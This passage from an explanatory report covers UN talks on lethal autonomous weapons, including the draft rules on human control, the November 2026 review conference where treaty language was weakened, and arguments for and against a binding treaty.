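How people must control such a weapon is less clear. A December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with limits on targets, duration and area. It also provided for timely deactivation, self-destruction or both. If self-destruction alone is enough, a weapon with a timer and no command link could comply. Before the report's adoption, Türkiye put on record its interpretation that the report does not require constant direct human control or preclude autonomous functions within mission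 limits that a person has authorised. That reading would allow a drone to keep searching after it loses contact. Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that the report does not close the gap for weapons that operate unobserved.

Paragraph 25 also does not distinguish between a weapon that uses its own camera and one that uses another ship's radar, or between fresh and old data. A group that wanted to address shared data directly could require states to record the origin and age of a target's identification, whether or not the final step is autonomous. Such a rule would fit naturally with the provisions on predictability and traceability that the ICRC (2026) discussed in its comments on the July draft.

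### The November conference and the case for a treaty

The report went to the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had argued that the report understated the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. A clear majority at the conference initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.

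The convention works by consensus, however, so one state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the final night. A "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

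The expert group will therefore work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward", and it is one, because states had never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons. Løvold, who favours a treaty, is also right that the process gives Russia and the United States a veto over any binding rules.

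Opponents of a treaty argue that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The United States prefers voluntary norms. The argument has some merit, because Article 57 already forbids many of the worst uses, and a new treaty would not have made the officers in the Minab case check their database. General standards can also adapt to new technology, whereas a detailed rule about links or software may be out of date within a few years.

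Supporters reply that the existing rules were written for human decisions and leave gaps in accountability. The ICRC (2026) also warns that these weapons will spread to armed groups and criminals. It wants to ban only the kinds it considers most unacceptable, which are those with unpredictable effects and those that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on targets, time, area and situation. The ICRC points out that states banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in battle, which was much easier than banning a weapon that armies already relied on.

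Lawyers disagree on whether a commander may launch a weapon over a road that civilians use if nobody can stop it for two hours. This dispute over recall is a good argument for a new treaty, because it shows that existing law is not clear enough. A treaty could answer the question with a time limit or a requirement for a command link. The argument is weaker for networks in which a person approves each strike, since the current proposals mostly concern weapons that select targets on their own.

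According to Jurist, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. These states could draft a treaty outside the convention, as states did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined that ban, yet the ICRC credits it with greatly reducing the number of mine victims. Military pressure has since weakened the ban, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all worried about Russia, have recently left it.
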